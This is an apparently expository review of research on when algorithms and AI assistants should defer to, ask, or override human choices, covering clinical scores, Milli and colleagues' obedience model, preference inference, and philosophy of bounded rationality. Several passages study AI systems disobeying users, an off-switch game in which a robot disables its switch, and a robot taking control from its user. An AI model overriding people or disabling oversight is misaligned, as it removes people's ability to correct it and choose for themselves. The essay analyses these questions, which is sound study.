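The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it sends home more than a quarter of the serious cases, so few hospitals would want it. Admitting patients with a score above 2 is more plausible. That rule misses slightly more serious cases than the doctors do but avoids many more unnecessary stays.

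The doctors knew something useful that this table doesn't show and that no algorithm could extract from the score's nine inputs, although a simple rule based on the same inputs was arguably better than they were overall. Alur and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs, better in two and no different in the other 956. The chance of such a lopsided result from guessing is far below one in a thousand.

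The test doesn't show what the doctors knew. It may have been whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't included in the score. If so, the hospital could add a question about them to the form, just as a delivery company could add parking time to its route planner. The doctors' advantage would then shrink or disappear.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to have a procedure because she is there, which would make the decision to admit her look well informed. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that readmissions reveal many of the cases in which a doctor wrongly sent someone home. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the specialist mainly sees patients whom the emergency doctor has already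 admitted.

### When to ask for a second opinion

Even if doctors have useful information on average, a hospital still needs to know which patients to ask them about. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, with identical inputs within each group. Most groups contained only a handful of patients, far too few to show where the doctors' judgement was most useful.

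Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) offer a way round this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They put cases in the same group if no algorithm from a chosen family can usefully tell them apart, even when the records differ. Within each group, they check whether the human's judgement is related to the outcome, and use it only where it is. They prove that, apart from a small approximation error, this lowers the average squared error of the predictions in a group by at least

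$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2$$

compared with the best algorithm in the family. The covariance measures how closely the judgement and the outcome go together.

Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and the algorithms can't distinguish them from the other half. Their best prediction is a 50% chance for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. A doctor says "yes" to half the group and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer she gives. If the system predicts 70% when she says yes and 30% when she says no, the error falls to 0.21. The covariance is 0.1, so the formula also gives an improvement of 0.04. If she were right only half the time, the covariance would be zero and her answers wouldn't change the system's predictions.

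Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the right answer. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms diagnosed with a collapse, the radiologists' answers were more closely related to the truth than the algorithms' were.

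The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 didn't. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but also cleared 17 of the 106 who were ill. That makes 107 correct answers, compared with 106 for the algorithms. If missing a collapsed lung does much more harm than a false alarm, a hospital would do better to treat the radiologist's opinion as further evidence than to replace the algorithms' answers with it. When this radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to 49%, which could be a good reason to examine the patient again.

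The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients. They must have seen something in the images that the eight algorithms missed. An assistant with more computation can therefore learn from a person even when both have the same facts, if its training hasn't taught it to use those facts as well as the person does. Newer algorithms might close this gap. The radiologists may also have had an advantage because other radiologists supplied the answers counted as correct, and people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

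For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used small decision trees as the family of algorithms. The trees sorted more than 5,000 possible patient profiles into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information. With so few groups, a hospital could set a simple policy for each one, either asking the doctor or relying on the score.

In many hospitals, the doctor decides when to listen to the algorithm. One doctor might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure because she thinks it underestimates their risk, while a colleague ignores it for everyone over 65. The algorithm that is most accurate across all patients may not be the most accurate for those on whom doctors use it. Alur and colleagues show that a single algorithm can be close to the best for all its users if each of them ignores it according to a simple rule based on the patient's record. If doctors ignore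 it for arbitrary reasons, only a perfect predictor would be close to the best for all of them.

### Many cases and a measurable outcome

These methods need many comparable cases. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients revealed anything about the doctors' knowledge, and the patients in each pair had to match on all nine inputs. An assistant that helps someone choose between a short holiday now and a longer one next year may see her make that choice only once. It could compare her with thousands of other users, but two employees with the same job, salary and dates may want different things from a holiday, so differences between their choices may not reflect better or worse judgement.

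The methods also need an outcome that everyone accepts and someone can measure. Doctors and patients agree that an untreated heart attack is bad, and a hospital can find out who had one. No later event would show as clearly whether Omar was right to eat the cake. The assistant could ask him next month whether he regrets it, but his answer might depend on his mood or on what the assistant had since told him about cake.

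Alur and colleagues also limit their methods to predictions that don't change the outcome. A radiologist's opinion doesn't affect whether a lung has already collapsed, but an assistant gives advice to change what happens next. If it persuades most of its users to wait for the longer holiday, it will get few reports about the shorter one. Those reports will come mostly from people who had a special reason to go, so they won't show how the others would have enjoyed it.

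## A simulated robot that must obey or override

A robot that takes orders from one person often has little more than those orders to learn from, whereas a hospital can learn when to trust its doctors by comparing thousands of their decisions with patient outcomes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether such a robot should always follow orders. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The paper is an early formal treatment of the question, and its evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no real people or robots.

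### Learning from orders

In the model, a person gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but at first only she knows what that is. Each action $a$ has features $\phi(a)$, such as how long it takes and how much it costs. Its value to her is a weighted sum of those features:

$$R(a)=\theta^{T}\phi(a)$$

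The weights $\theta$ are her preferences, which the robot has to infer from her orders. She doesn't always order the best action. Her mistakes are random and follow the Boltzmann model from the opening section, so she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

Suppose a woman tells her self-driving car each morning to take the motorway or the coast road. The motorway is better for her by 1 unit if she cares more about time, and the coast road is better by 1 unit if she cares more about scenery. If $\beta$ is 1, she orders the better road 73% of the time. The car starts with no idea which she prefers, and she orders the motorway on seven of the first ten mornings. Each order changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so the odds that she prefers the motorway are then about 55 to 1. If she orders the coast road on the eleventh morning, the odds only fall to about 20 to 1, and a car that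 acts on its estimate will take the motorway anyway.

A car that always obeyed would take the better road 73% of the time, however long she owned it. The other car would get close to 100%, which would be worth an extra 0.27 units a morning. It has no more information about the roads than she does, but it can average out her mistakes.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of $\theta$ never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they always act alike, which happens only if the person never makes mistakes. In the paper's simulations, each round offered ten actions with ten features, and the robot's advantage grew as its obedience fell. In the long run, it followed an order only when the order was the best one available.

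The advantage was eventually larger for people who made more mistakes, but took longer to appear because their orders were less informative. If $\beta$ were 0.5 in the example, the woman would order the better road only 62% of the time. The car could then gain up to 0.38 units a morning, but each order would change the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, warn that, by this argument, a robot that serves an imperfect person best by disobeying her may serve her better still by taking control away from her. They note that their formal model doesn't represent self-determination. Neither does the car example, where the woman loses nothing when the car ignores her, as long as it takes the better road.

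### When the robot's model of her is wrong

The proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of how often the human makes mistakes and which features matter to her. Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when either part of the model is wrong.

Misjudging how often she makes mistakes does no harm if the robot uses *maximum likelihood*, which means acting on the preferences that would make her past orders most probable. In the example, such a car takes whichever road she has ordered more often, whatever value of $\beta$ it assumes. The theoretically optimal robot is more sensitive to this error, because it weighs her orders against its prior beliefs. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that she prefers the motorway, but she orders the coast road every morning. It obeys from the third morning if it correctly assumes that $\beta$ is 1, but only from the ninth if it wrongly assumes that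 $\beta$ is 0.25.

A robot that uses maximum likelihood is also at least as likely to obey her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. Milli and colleagues therefore consider it a good approximation that gives people the benefit of the doubt early on. But this applies only to errors about the amount of random noise, not to systematic biases.

Leaving out a feature is more dangerous. Suppose the woman takes the coast road on mornings when she delivers shopping to her mother, who lives there. The car's model includes time and scenery but not her mother, so the car treats those orders as mistakes and stays on the motorway. More data makes this worse, because she orders the motorway on most mornings, and those orders strengthen the car's estimate that she prefers it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they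 should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

Irrelevant features did much less harm. Robots with them were more obedient than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. A car that considered dozens of possible reasons to take the coast road would obey for longer while it ruled them out.

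### A check for missing features

Designers can't list everything a person cares about, so Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that something is missing. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed using maximum likelihood on that order alone. It should nearly always find that it would have, because some set of weights can usually make a single order the best choice.

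The exceptions are orders that no weights can explain. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so if she keeps ordering it, she probably cares about something that isn't in the model. A robot that sees too many orders like this during the trial remains obedient afterwards. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

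The check wouldn't help the woman with the two roads. With only two options, each is the better choice under some weights, so no single order looks strange. The car would pass its trial and then start driving past her mother's turning. Checking the pattern of her orders could work better. If she asked for the coast road only on Thursdays, those orders would be unlikely to be random mistakes.

Later papers have formalized related choices between deferring and acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a person, and treats a refusal to defer as disabling its off-switch. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean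 Utilities* adds shutdown instructions to a similar game and requires that the robot neither block a shutdown nor cause one. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the person as a leader and the machine as a follower that may refuse to obey.

### Overriding, asking or leaving the choice alone

Milli and colleagues' robot can obey or disobey, but it can't ask the person why she gave an order. A simple calculation shows how valuable asking can be.

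Suppose an assistant sees a choice that looks like a mistake, and let $q$ be the probability that the person has a hidden rationale. Correcting a true mistake gains 10, while overriding a choice that had a hidden rationale loses 100. On average, overriding is worth

$$10(1-q)-100q=10-110q$$

Leaving the choice alone is worth 0, so overriding is better than doing nothing only if $q$ is below 1/11, or about 9%.

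Now suppose the assistant can ask her, which costs 2 in time and annoyance and always reveals the truth. It then corrects the choice if it was a mistake and leaves it alone otherwise, which is worth

$$10(1-q)-2=8-10q$$

| Probability of a hidden rationale | Override | Ask | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **8.9** | 7.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | **7.5** | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | **3** | 0 |
| 90% | −89 | −1 | **0** |

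Overriding is best when $q$ is below 2%, asking is best between 2% and 80%, and leaving the choice alone is best above 80%. Between 2% and 9%, overriding is better than leaving the choice alone but worse than asking.

In general, if a correction gains $G$, a wrongful override loses $L$ and asking a question loses $c$, the assistant should override when $q$ is below $c/L$ and leave the choice alone when $q$ is above $1-c/G$. Asking is never best if the first threshold is higher than the second. The gain doesn't affect the choice between overriding and asking, because the assistant corrects a mistake either way. If asking lost only 0.1, overriding without asking would make sense only when $q$ was below 0.1%.

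The rule fails if the assistant is overconfident about $q$. Suppose it puts $q$ at 1% and overrides, expecting to gain 8.9, but people actually have a hidden rationale for 20% of such choices. It then loses 12 on average each time, whereas asking would have gained 6. The assistant also never asks the question that could expose its error, because at 1% asking seems to prevent an expected loss of only 1 and lowers the payoff by 2. The car without a feature for the woman's mother is an extreme case. It gives her real reason a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

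An assistant can partly protect itself by allowing for faults in its own model. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has left out something important, and it puts $q$ at 50% if so and at 1% if not. Its overall estimate of $q$ is then 5.9%, so it should ask.

People can't always explain their reasons, either. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. Suppose one in ten people with a hidden rationale can't explain it, and the assistant overrides them. Asking is now worth $8-20q$, so it is better than leaving the choice alone only when $q$ is below 40%, rather than 80%.

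### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

A company or hospital with many similar cases and a measurable outcome can estimate $q$ by counting how often people's departures turned out well. An assistant that has only a person's behaviour can't do this, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine $q$.

A person can be described by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

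The woman in the car might be perfectly rational and want the roads she orders. She might want the opposite and order the wrong road every time. Or she might not care which road she takes and order out of habit. All three explanations predict the same order every morning, so the car can't tell them apart by watching her for longer.

The second and third explanations seem contrived, but preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any reasonable programming language, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Reversing both the wants and the planner turns a program for any explanation into one for its opposite, and takes very little extra code. The three explanations above also have programs about as short as any explanation can have, since each needs little more than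 a description of what she does.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect people's prices more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is longer, and they call this a conjecture. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on it, and an assistant that pursued the opposite of what a person wants would do as much harm as it could.

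People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible, and that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. An assistant would need some of these assumptions built in.

The robot could also use evidence about how a person reached a decision. In one example, a poker player with a very strong hand stays in against a confident opponent. If she wants his money, she has probably looked at the cards and expects to win. But she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She stays in either way, but if the robot knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about his behaviour, it could tell which she wanted.

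### Assuming the wrong bias

An assistant might also assume that people have particular biases, as Evans and colleagues did when they modelled temptation. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much it matters to assume the right bias. They simulated people who departed from rational choice in eight ways, including random error, over-optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. A learner then tried to infer from each person's actions what she wanted.

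The learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. This happened when she had a systematic bias but the learner assumed her mistakes were random. In one simulation, a person walked to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see as far as a larger one. The learner assumed she could see both, and inferred that the nearer reward was worth almost as much to her as the larger one.

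With the right model, the learner could find out more from some biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her preferences. A driver who planned only a few steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. There were four possible sets of preferences, and after watching the driver who planned furthest ahead, the learner did no better than if it had given each set a probability of 25%. After watching the most short-sighted driver, its score was equivalent to giving the true set a probability of about 50%.

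The same thing happened in randomly generated decision problems. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality were, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour, as long as the learner knew the kind and the strength. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, often still did much better than one that assumed random error.

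These results support using specific models of bias when there is good evidence for them. But Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single bias that they had specified, and no hidden rationale. They used simulations because nobody can check the learner's answer against what a real person truly wants. An assistant that tried to check its estimate of $q$ would have the same problem.

### Whether a cost of thinking can explain anything

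Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer the more general assumption of resource rationality because it means looking for a person's reasons, whereas a bias towards simplicity means looking for the simplest mechanism that would reproduce her behaviour. Resource rationality also allows for mistakes.

This assumption rules out one of the three explanations of the woman's orders, that every morning she picks the road she doesn't want, because no shortage of time or memory would make that efficient. But it can't rule out that she wants exactly what she orders, since she would then be perfectly rational. So the assumption narrows the possibilities, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim, but the assistant still needs some idea of what people are likely to want.

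A common objection is that a modeller who can freely choose how much weight to give the effort of thinking can make almost any behaviour look resource-rational. Suppose a shopper buys a product worth 7 to her when one worth 10 was further along the shelf. If the effort of looking further outweighed the extra 3, she was right to stop. If she buys one worth 2 tomorrow, the modeller can assume that the effort outweighed the extra 8, so an assistant that reasoned this way would never find a plain error.

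Lieder and Griffiths reply that each resource-rational model makes predictions that can be wrong. This reply works if the modeller keeps the costs fixed from one choice to the next or measures them separately. If the same shopper regularly walks to the end of the shelf for a gain of 1, then looking costs her less than 1, and that cost can't explain why she gave up a gain of 3. The bus experiments met this standard, because the researchers set the penalty for each second of thought in advance. Such predictions can also fail, as in the redwood study, where time pressure didn't significantly strengthen anchoring.

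The reply is convincing for well-designed experiments, but it helps an assistant much less. Even researchers have rarely measured people's mental limits independently, and an assistant would need to know a particular person's limits on a given day.

### What language models assume about people

An assistant built on a language model may have no explicit model of human error, but it will still have picked up assumptions about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict a large collection of real people's choices between gambles.

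When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they predicted much more rational behaviour than people showed. Predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what humans had chosen.

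They also tested how the models infer preferences. The models read descriptions of 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so they would find the model's inferences sensible even when those inferences were wrong. This is a problem for Armstrong's suggestion of relying on people's models of each other.

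An assistant that shared this assumption would probably respect too many choices. It might take a careless bet as evidence that the person enjoys risk, thereby overestimating $q$. A system with a fixed list of known biases is more likely to make the opposite error.

It is unclear whether newer models make the same assumption, because recent tests have mostly looked at the models' own choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. Like people, all of them chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat or an upgrade than when it was described as routine. Such descriptions are thought to make people care less about price and more about quality. Sun and colleagues could test for these changes in ten of the models, and found both in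 only 26% of the combinations of model and description type. A model can therefore make human-like choices for different reasons, so its own choices may not reliably predict what a person would do.

Guessing games give more direct evidence of what a model expects from others. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners who expect everyone else to reason perfectly would all pick 0, but people typically pick about 33 or 22. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites research in which language models played closer to 0 than people had in the original experiments. If the average is 33, the winning number is 22, so a model that picked 0 against people would overestimate them. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses the same game and concludes that models rate people's reasoning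 below their own. If that is right, the models it tested don't expect people to be perfectly rational, at least in this game.

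## Whether a rational shortcut has a claim to respect

An assistant with an accurate model of a person would still have to decide whether to correct or respect her choices. Suppose it knew that she had chosen badly because more thought wasn't worth the effort. She used her time sensibly, but it isn't obvious that this gives the assistant a reason to leave her choice alone.

### A good search that ends in the wrong room

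Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the venue, has at least three stars and includes breakfast, and she takes the first one that meets all four conditions. This strategy, called satisficing, spares her a lot of comparing. But she may pass over an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her booking.

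Her way of searching seems rational but her booking doesn't, which is the first of Thorstad's two paradoxes. Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and by that standard her booking is rational too. The philosopher Michael Slote held that a rational action only has to be good enough.

Thorstad rejects both answers. Against Slote, he considers a homeowner who could sell for more with no extra delay or risk but declines because the lower price is satisfactory. It is hard to see why refusing the extra money would be rational. Against Simon, he uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that accepting quick answers like this unchecked can be a sensible policy, because checking them all would take too much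 effort. Simon's view would then make the answer of 10 cents rational, but nobody who sees the mistake wants to keep it.

His own solution is to judge the procedure and the action separately. Suppose that satisficing gets the guest a room worth 60 to her on average, minus 5 for the effort, while comparing every room gets her one worth 70, minus 20. Satisficing is the better procedure, with a net value of 55 compared with 50. But if it leads her tonight to book a room worth 50 when one worth 70 is on the same page, she has booked the wrong room, because the effort of comparing counts against the longer search and not against the better room.

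This seems right, and it means that she may have booked the wrong room even if she searched reasonably. She can be blameless for stopping early and still want to hear about the other room before the free cancellation period ends.

Thorstad thinks a person can deliberate well and still be to blame. In another of his examples, a mother is so busy working out how to pay for food and electricity that she gives too little thought to repaying a loan, and her family loses its home. He considers how she used her attention rational but her decision to take the loan irrational, partly because her family could blame her for it. That reason is doubtful, since they could regret the loan without blaming her. An adviser doesn't have to settle whether she is to blame, because a warning before she signed would have helped her either way.

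### Whether resource rationality is a standard at all

Lieder (2020) presents resource rationality as a new definition of human rationality, which sounds like a standard for judging people. Lieder and Griffiths present their equations as a tool for building models, but they also describe bounded optimality as a realistic normative standard for mental strategies. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource rationality as a modeling tool but is unconvinced that it is a normative standard. A model could predict exactly when people will stop thinking without showing that they ought to stop then.

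In reply to their critics, Lieder and Griffiths base the standard's authority on expected utility theory. A resource-rational mind is the one that maximizes the person's own utility in the long run, within her limits. Because people differ in their goals and limits, Lieder and Griffiths want each person's rationality judged relative to her own. Someone who values knowledge of the universe above all else may be right to spend thousands of hours on astrophysics, while someone who doesn't care about it may be right to remain mistaken. They also stress that their equations define good mental procedures, not good actions, and that a procedure should be judged by its average results across all the situations a person might face.

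This is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it gives little reason to respect any particular choice. Lieder and Griffiths agree with Thorstad that a shortcut justified by its average results can still be the wrong one to use in a particular case. The defence also depends on expected utility, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

### How help changes the best procedure

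In Equation 3, $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a person's brain can run. Give her an assistant, $A$, and she can still do everything she could do before, but she can also ask for help. Let $V(h)$ be the expected utility of a procedure's result minus the cost of using it. Then

$$\max_{h\in H_{B+A}} V(h)\;\ge\;\max_{h\in H_B} V(h)$$

because adding options to a set can't make its best member worse. If asking takes effort worth 1 and gets the hotel guest a room worth 70, the new procedure is worth 69 and satisficing is still worth 55. Like the shopper's price comparison in the opening section, her shortcut is no longer the best procedure available.

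Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed when they work out her best heuristic, but they note that large enough changes in those limits, such as those caused by brain development or exhaustion, may require redoing the analysis. Easy access to reliable help seems to be a change of the same kind.

The case for the shortcut can return once all the costs of help are included. Let $G$ be what she gains by following good advice instead of her own shortcut, $L$ what she loses by following bad advice, $p$ the chance that the advice is good, and $c$ the cost of asking. Following the advice without checking it is worth

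$$pG-(1-p)L-c$$

If she can catch every error by checking, but checking takes away $k$ in value, then checking first is worth $pG-c-k$, compared with 0 for her own shortcut. In the table, $L$ is 40 and $c$ is 1.

| Situation | Follow unchecked | Check first | Own shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10, advice good 95% of the time, checking costs 3 | **6.5** | 5.5 | 0 |
| Gain of 10, advice good 80% of the time, checking costs 3 | −1 | **4** | 0 |
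| Gain of 10, advice good 80% of the time, checking costs 12 | −1 | −5 | **0** |
| Gain of 0.5, advice always good, checking costs 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | **0** |

So she does better without help when she can't rely on the advice and checking it is hard, as with a long rewrite of a computer program. She also does better without help when very little is at stake. Thorstad describes a shopper facing a shelf of artisanal vinegars, who could waste half an hour finding the best one. Asking even a perfect assistant might take more time than a better vinegar is worth.

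She also has to estimate $p$, and she may have good reason to put it low. Thorstad mentions a suggestion that distrusting expert advice may be a rational heuristic, although it sometimes leads to bad choices. Someone who ignores all travel recommendations because most of them are advertisements will ignore an honest one too. An honest assistant can make its advice easier to check, for example by linking to the $100 room so that she can compare the two herself.

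Deciding when to ask also takes thought, which leads to Thorstad's second paradox. Before deciding how much to save for retirement, a person could decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a way of making it, and so on without end. Thorstad replies that people may face only the first few of these problems, because they can't deliberate about the rest, and that each can have its own rational solution. In practice, a person might use a rough rule, such as asking about anything that costs more than $200. The rule will sometimes be wrong, so she won't always get the full benefit that the inequality seems to imply. If she asks about everything, she may also get worse at deciding alone, which will matter when the assistant isn't available.

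The larger set still contains only procedures that she can use, such as telling the assistant to book whatever it thinks best. It doesn't include the assistant changing her booking without asking, so the inequality doesn't support that.

### What a better-informed self would want

An assistant could instead aim for what the person would want if she had thought longer and knew more. The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential version of this idea in 1986. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed and rational version of him, "Lonnie-Plus", would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's test is what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie as he is, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. For example, he might well want Lonnie to have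 a phrasebook even though he doesn't need one himself.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without getting him what he wants.

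This approach explains why a wise friend doesn't simply do as we ask, and it measures the friend's help by our own aims. It also fits how people usually react when they discover a mistake. When the hotel guest learns that a better room was available, she doesn't insist on the worse one just because her search was sensible.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be informed enough to play the advisor's part. To compare two lives properly, the advisor would have to know what each is like, but some kinds of experience exclude each other. Someone who has lived in many places can't also know what it is like to live in a small religious community and never have known anything else. Sobel also worried that a vastly superior advisor might see our lives as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and not want them to continue. In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati asked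 why such an advisor should have authority over us. Absorbing all that experience might give the advisor a different temperament and different concerns, which we might have no reason to adopt.

These objections are convincing against an advisor who has experienced every possible life, but they are weak in the hotel case. The guest who learns about one more room is recognizably the same person and can confirm the advice as soon as she hears it. Yudkowsky distinguished conclusions a person would accept at once from those she would need a long education to understand. The further an assistant extrapolates, the less the person can check its conclusions, and the more it relies on its own idea of how she would develop.

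Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also link preferences to what people would do with more thought and information, and they see this link as an attraction of resource rationality. But they think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that this process sometimes doesn't rank the options. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She might think about this for years, understand both options perfectly, and still be unable to say which is better. An assistant that chose for her would be making the trade-off itself. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than try to maximize how well it satisfies one person's preferences.

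### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

Economists have a similar idea, called *preference purification*, in which an analyst removes the effects of bias from a person's choices to find out what she really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

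One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had to choose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug, and then said what they would sell it for, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

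Suppose one student would have given either answer, depending on how the experimenters put the question. Both valuations imply that she should sell the mug for $10 and keep it if offered $2, but at $5 one implies selling and the other implies keeping. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to rely on the preferences that stay the same across contexts and accept whatever ambiguity remains. Infante and colleagues find the result rather unhelpful because it leaves many pairs of options unranked. It could still be useful for an assistant to know that it has an answer at $10 but not at $5.

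To show that better reasoning might not remove the ambiguity, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and perfect recall of everything ever published, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner might be immune to this effect if Joe chooses the cake only because he overlooks the fruit. But if seeing the cake makes Joe want it, no fact or calculation shows that the desire is a mistake. Infante and colleagues conclude that it is a basic misconception to blame errors of reasoning whenever choices depend on context.

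They don't deny that people make mistakes. Some households overpay for electricity because the tariffs are too complicated to compare. The electricity is identical and nearly everyone would rather pay less, so overpaying is a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on the household's perceptions. Their objection applies where no such standard exists, as with the mug and other valuations that may not reflect any settled preference.

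In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) answers the charge that purification relies on a mysterious inner agent by understanding it in terms of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This helps an assistant less with the mug, because the student could make her valuations consistent at $3, $7 or any price between.

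Sometimes a decision can't wait for a person to reconsider her choices. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Some economists propose fitting a model of biased choice to those answers, replacing the biased parameters with the values that expected utility theory requires, and choosing with the corrected model. This seems defensible, because someone has to decide and the patient can't. But the same economists recommend, where possible, interviewing patients and asking them to reconsider answers that conflict. An AI assistant can usually ask a conscious user to do the same.

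Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent number who die. If a patient thinks through her decision with an assistant, what she would want "after more thought" will therefore depend partly on how the assistant talks to her. The assistant could give her both figures and let her see whether her answer changes. If it does, more conversation might produce a firm preference, but the assistant couldn't claim that she had held it all along.

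### Values that began as a way to save effort

Suppose people are loyal to their friends because, at some point in the mind's development, loyalty was easier than constantly calculating who was worth helping. This is speculative, but it illustrates a worry about removing every product of human limits. An assistant that could do the calculation instantly might advise a woman to drop a friend who had become ill and had little left to offer. She would no longer need the shortcut, but she visits her friend because she cares about him, not to save herself a calculation. As with the taste for cake, her desire isn't shown to be a mistake just because the original reason for it is gone.

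A shortcut can also gain value within a single life. Kanwal and Tran cite the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people don't choose all their goals in advance but form and revise them as they act. They also cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A man might start phoning his mother at six every Sunday because a fixed time saves him from planning. Years later, the call may be part of what their relationship means to both of them. An assistant that moved it to a more efficient time each week would spoil the habit, even though he would still be spared the planning.

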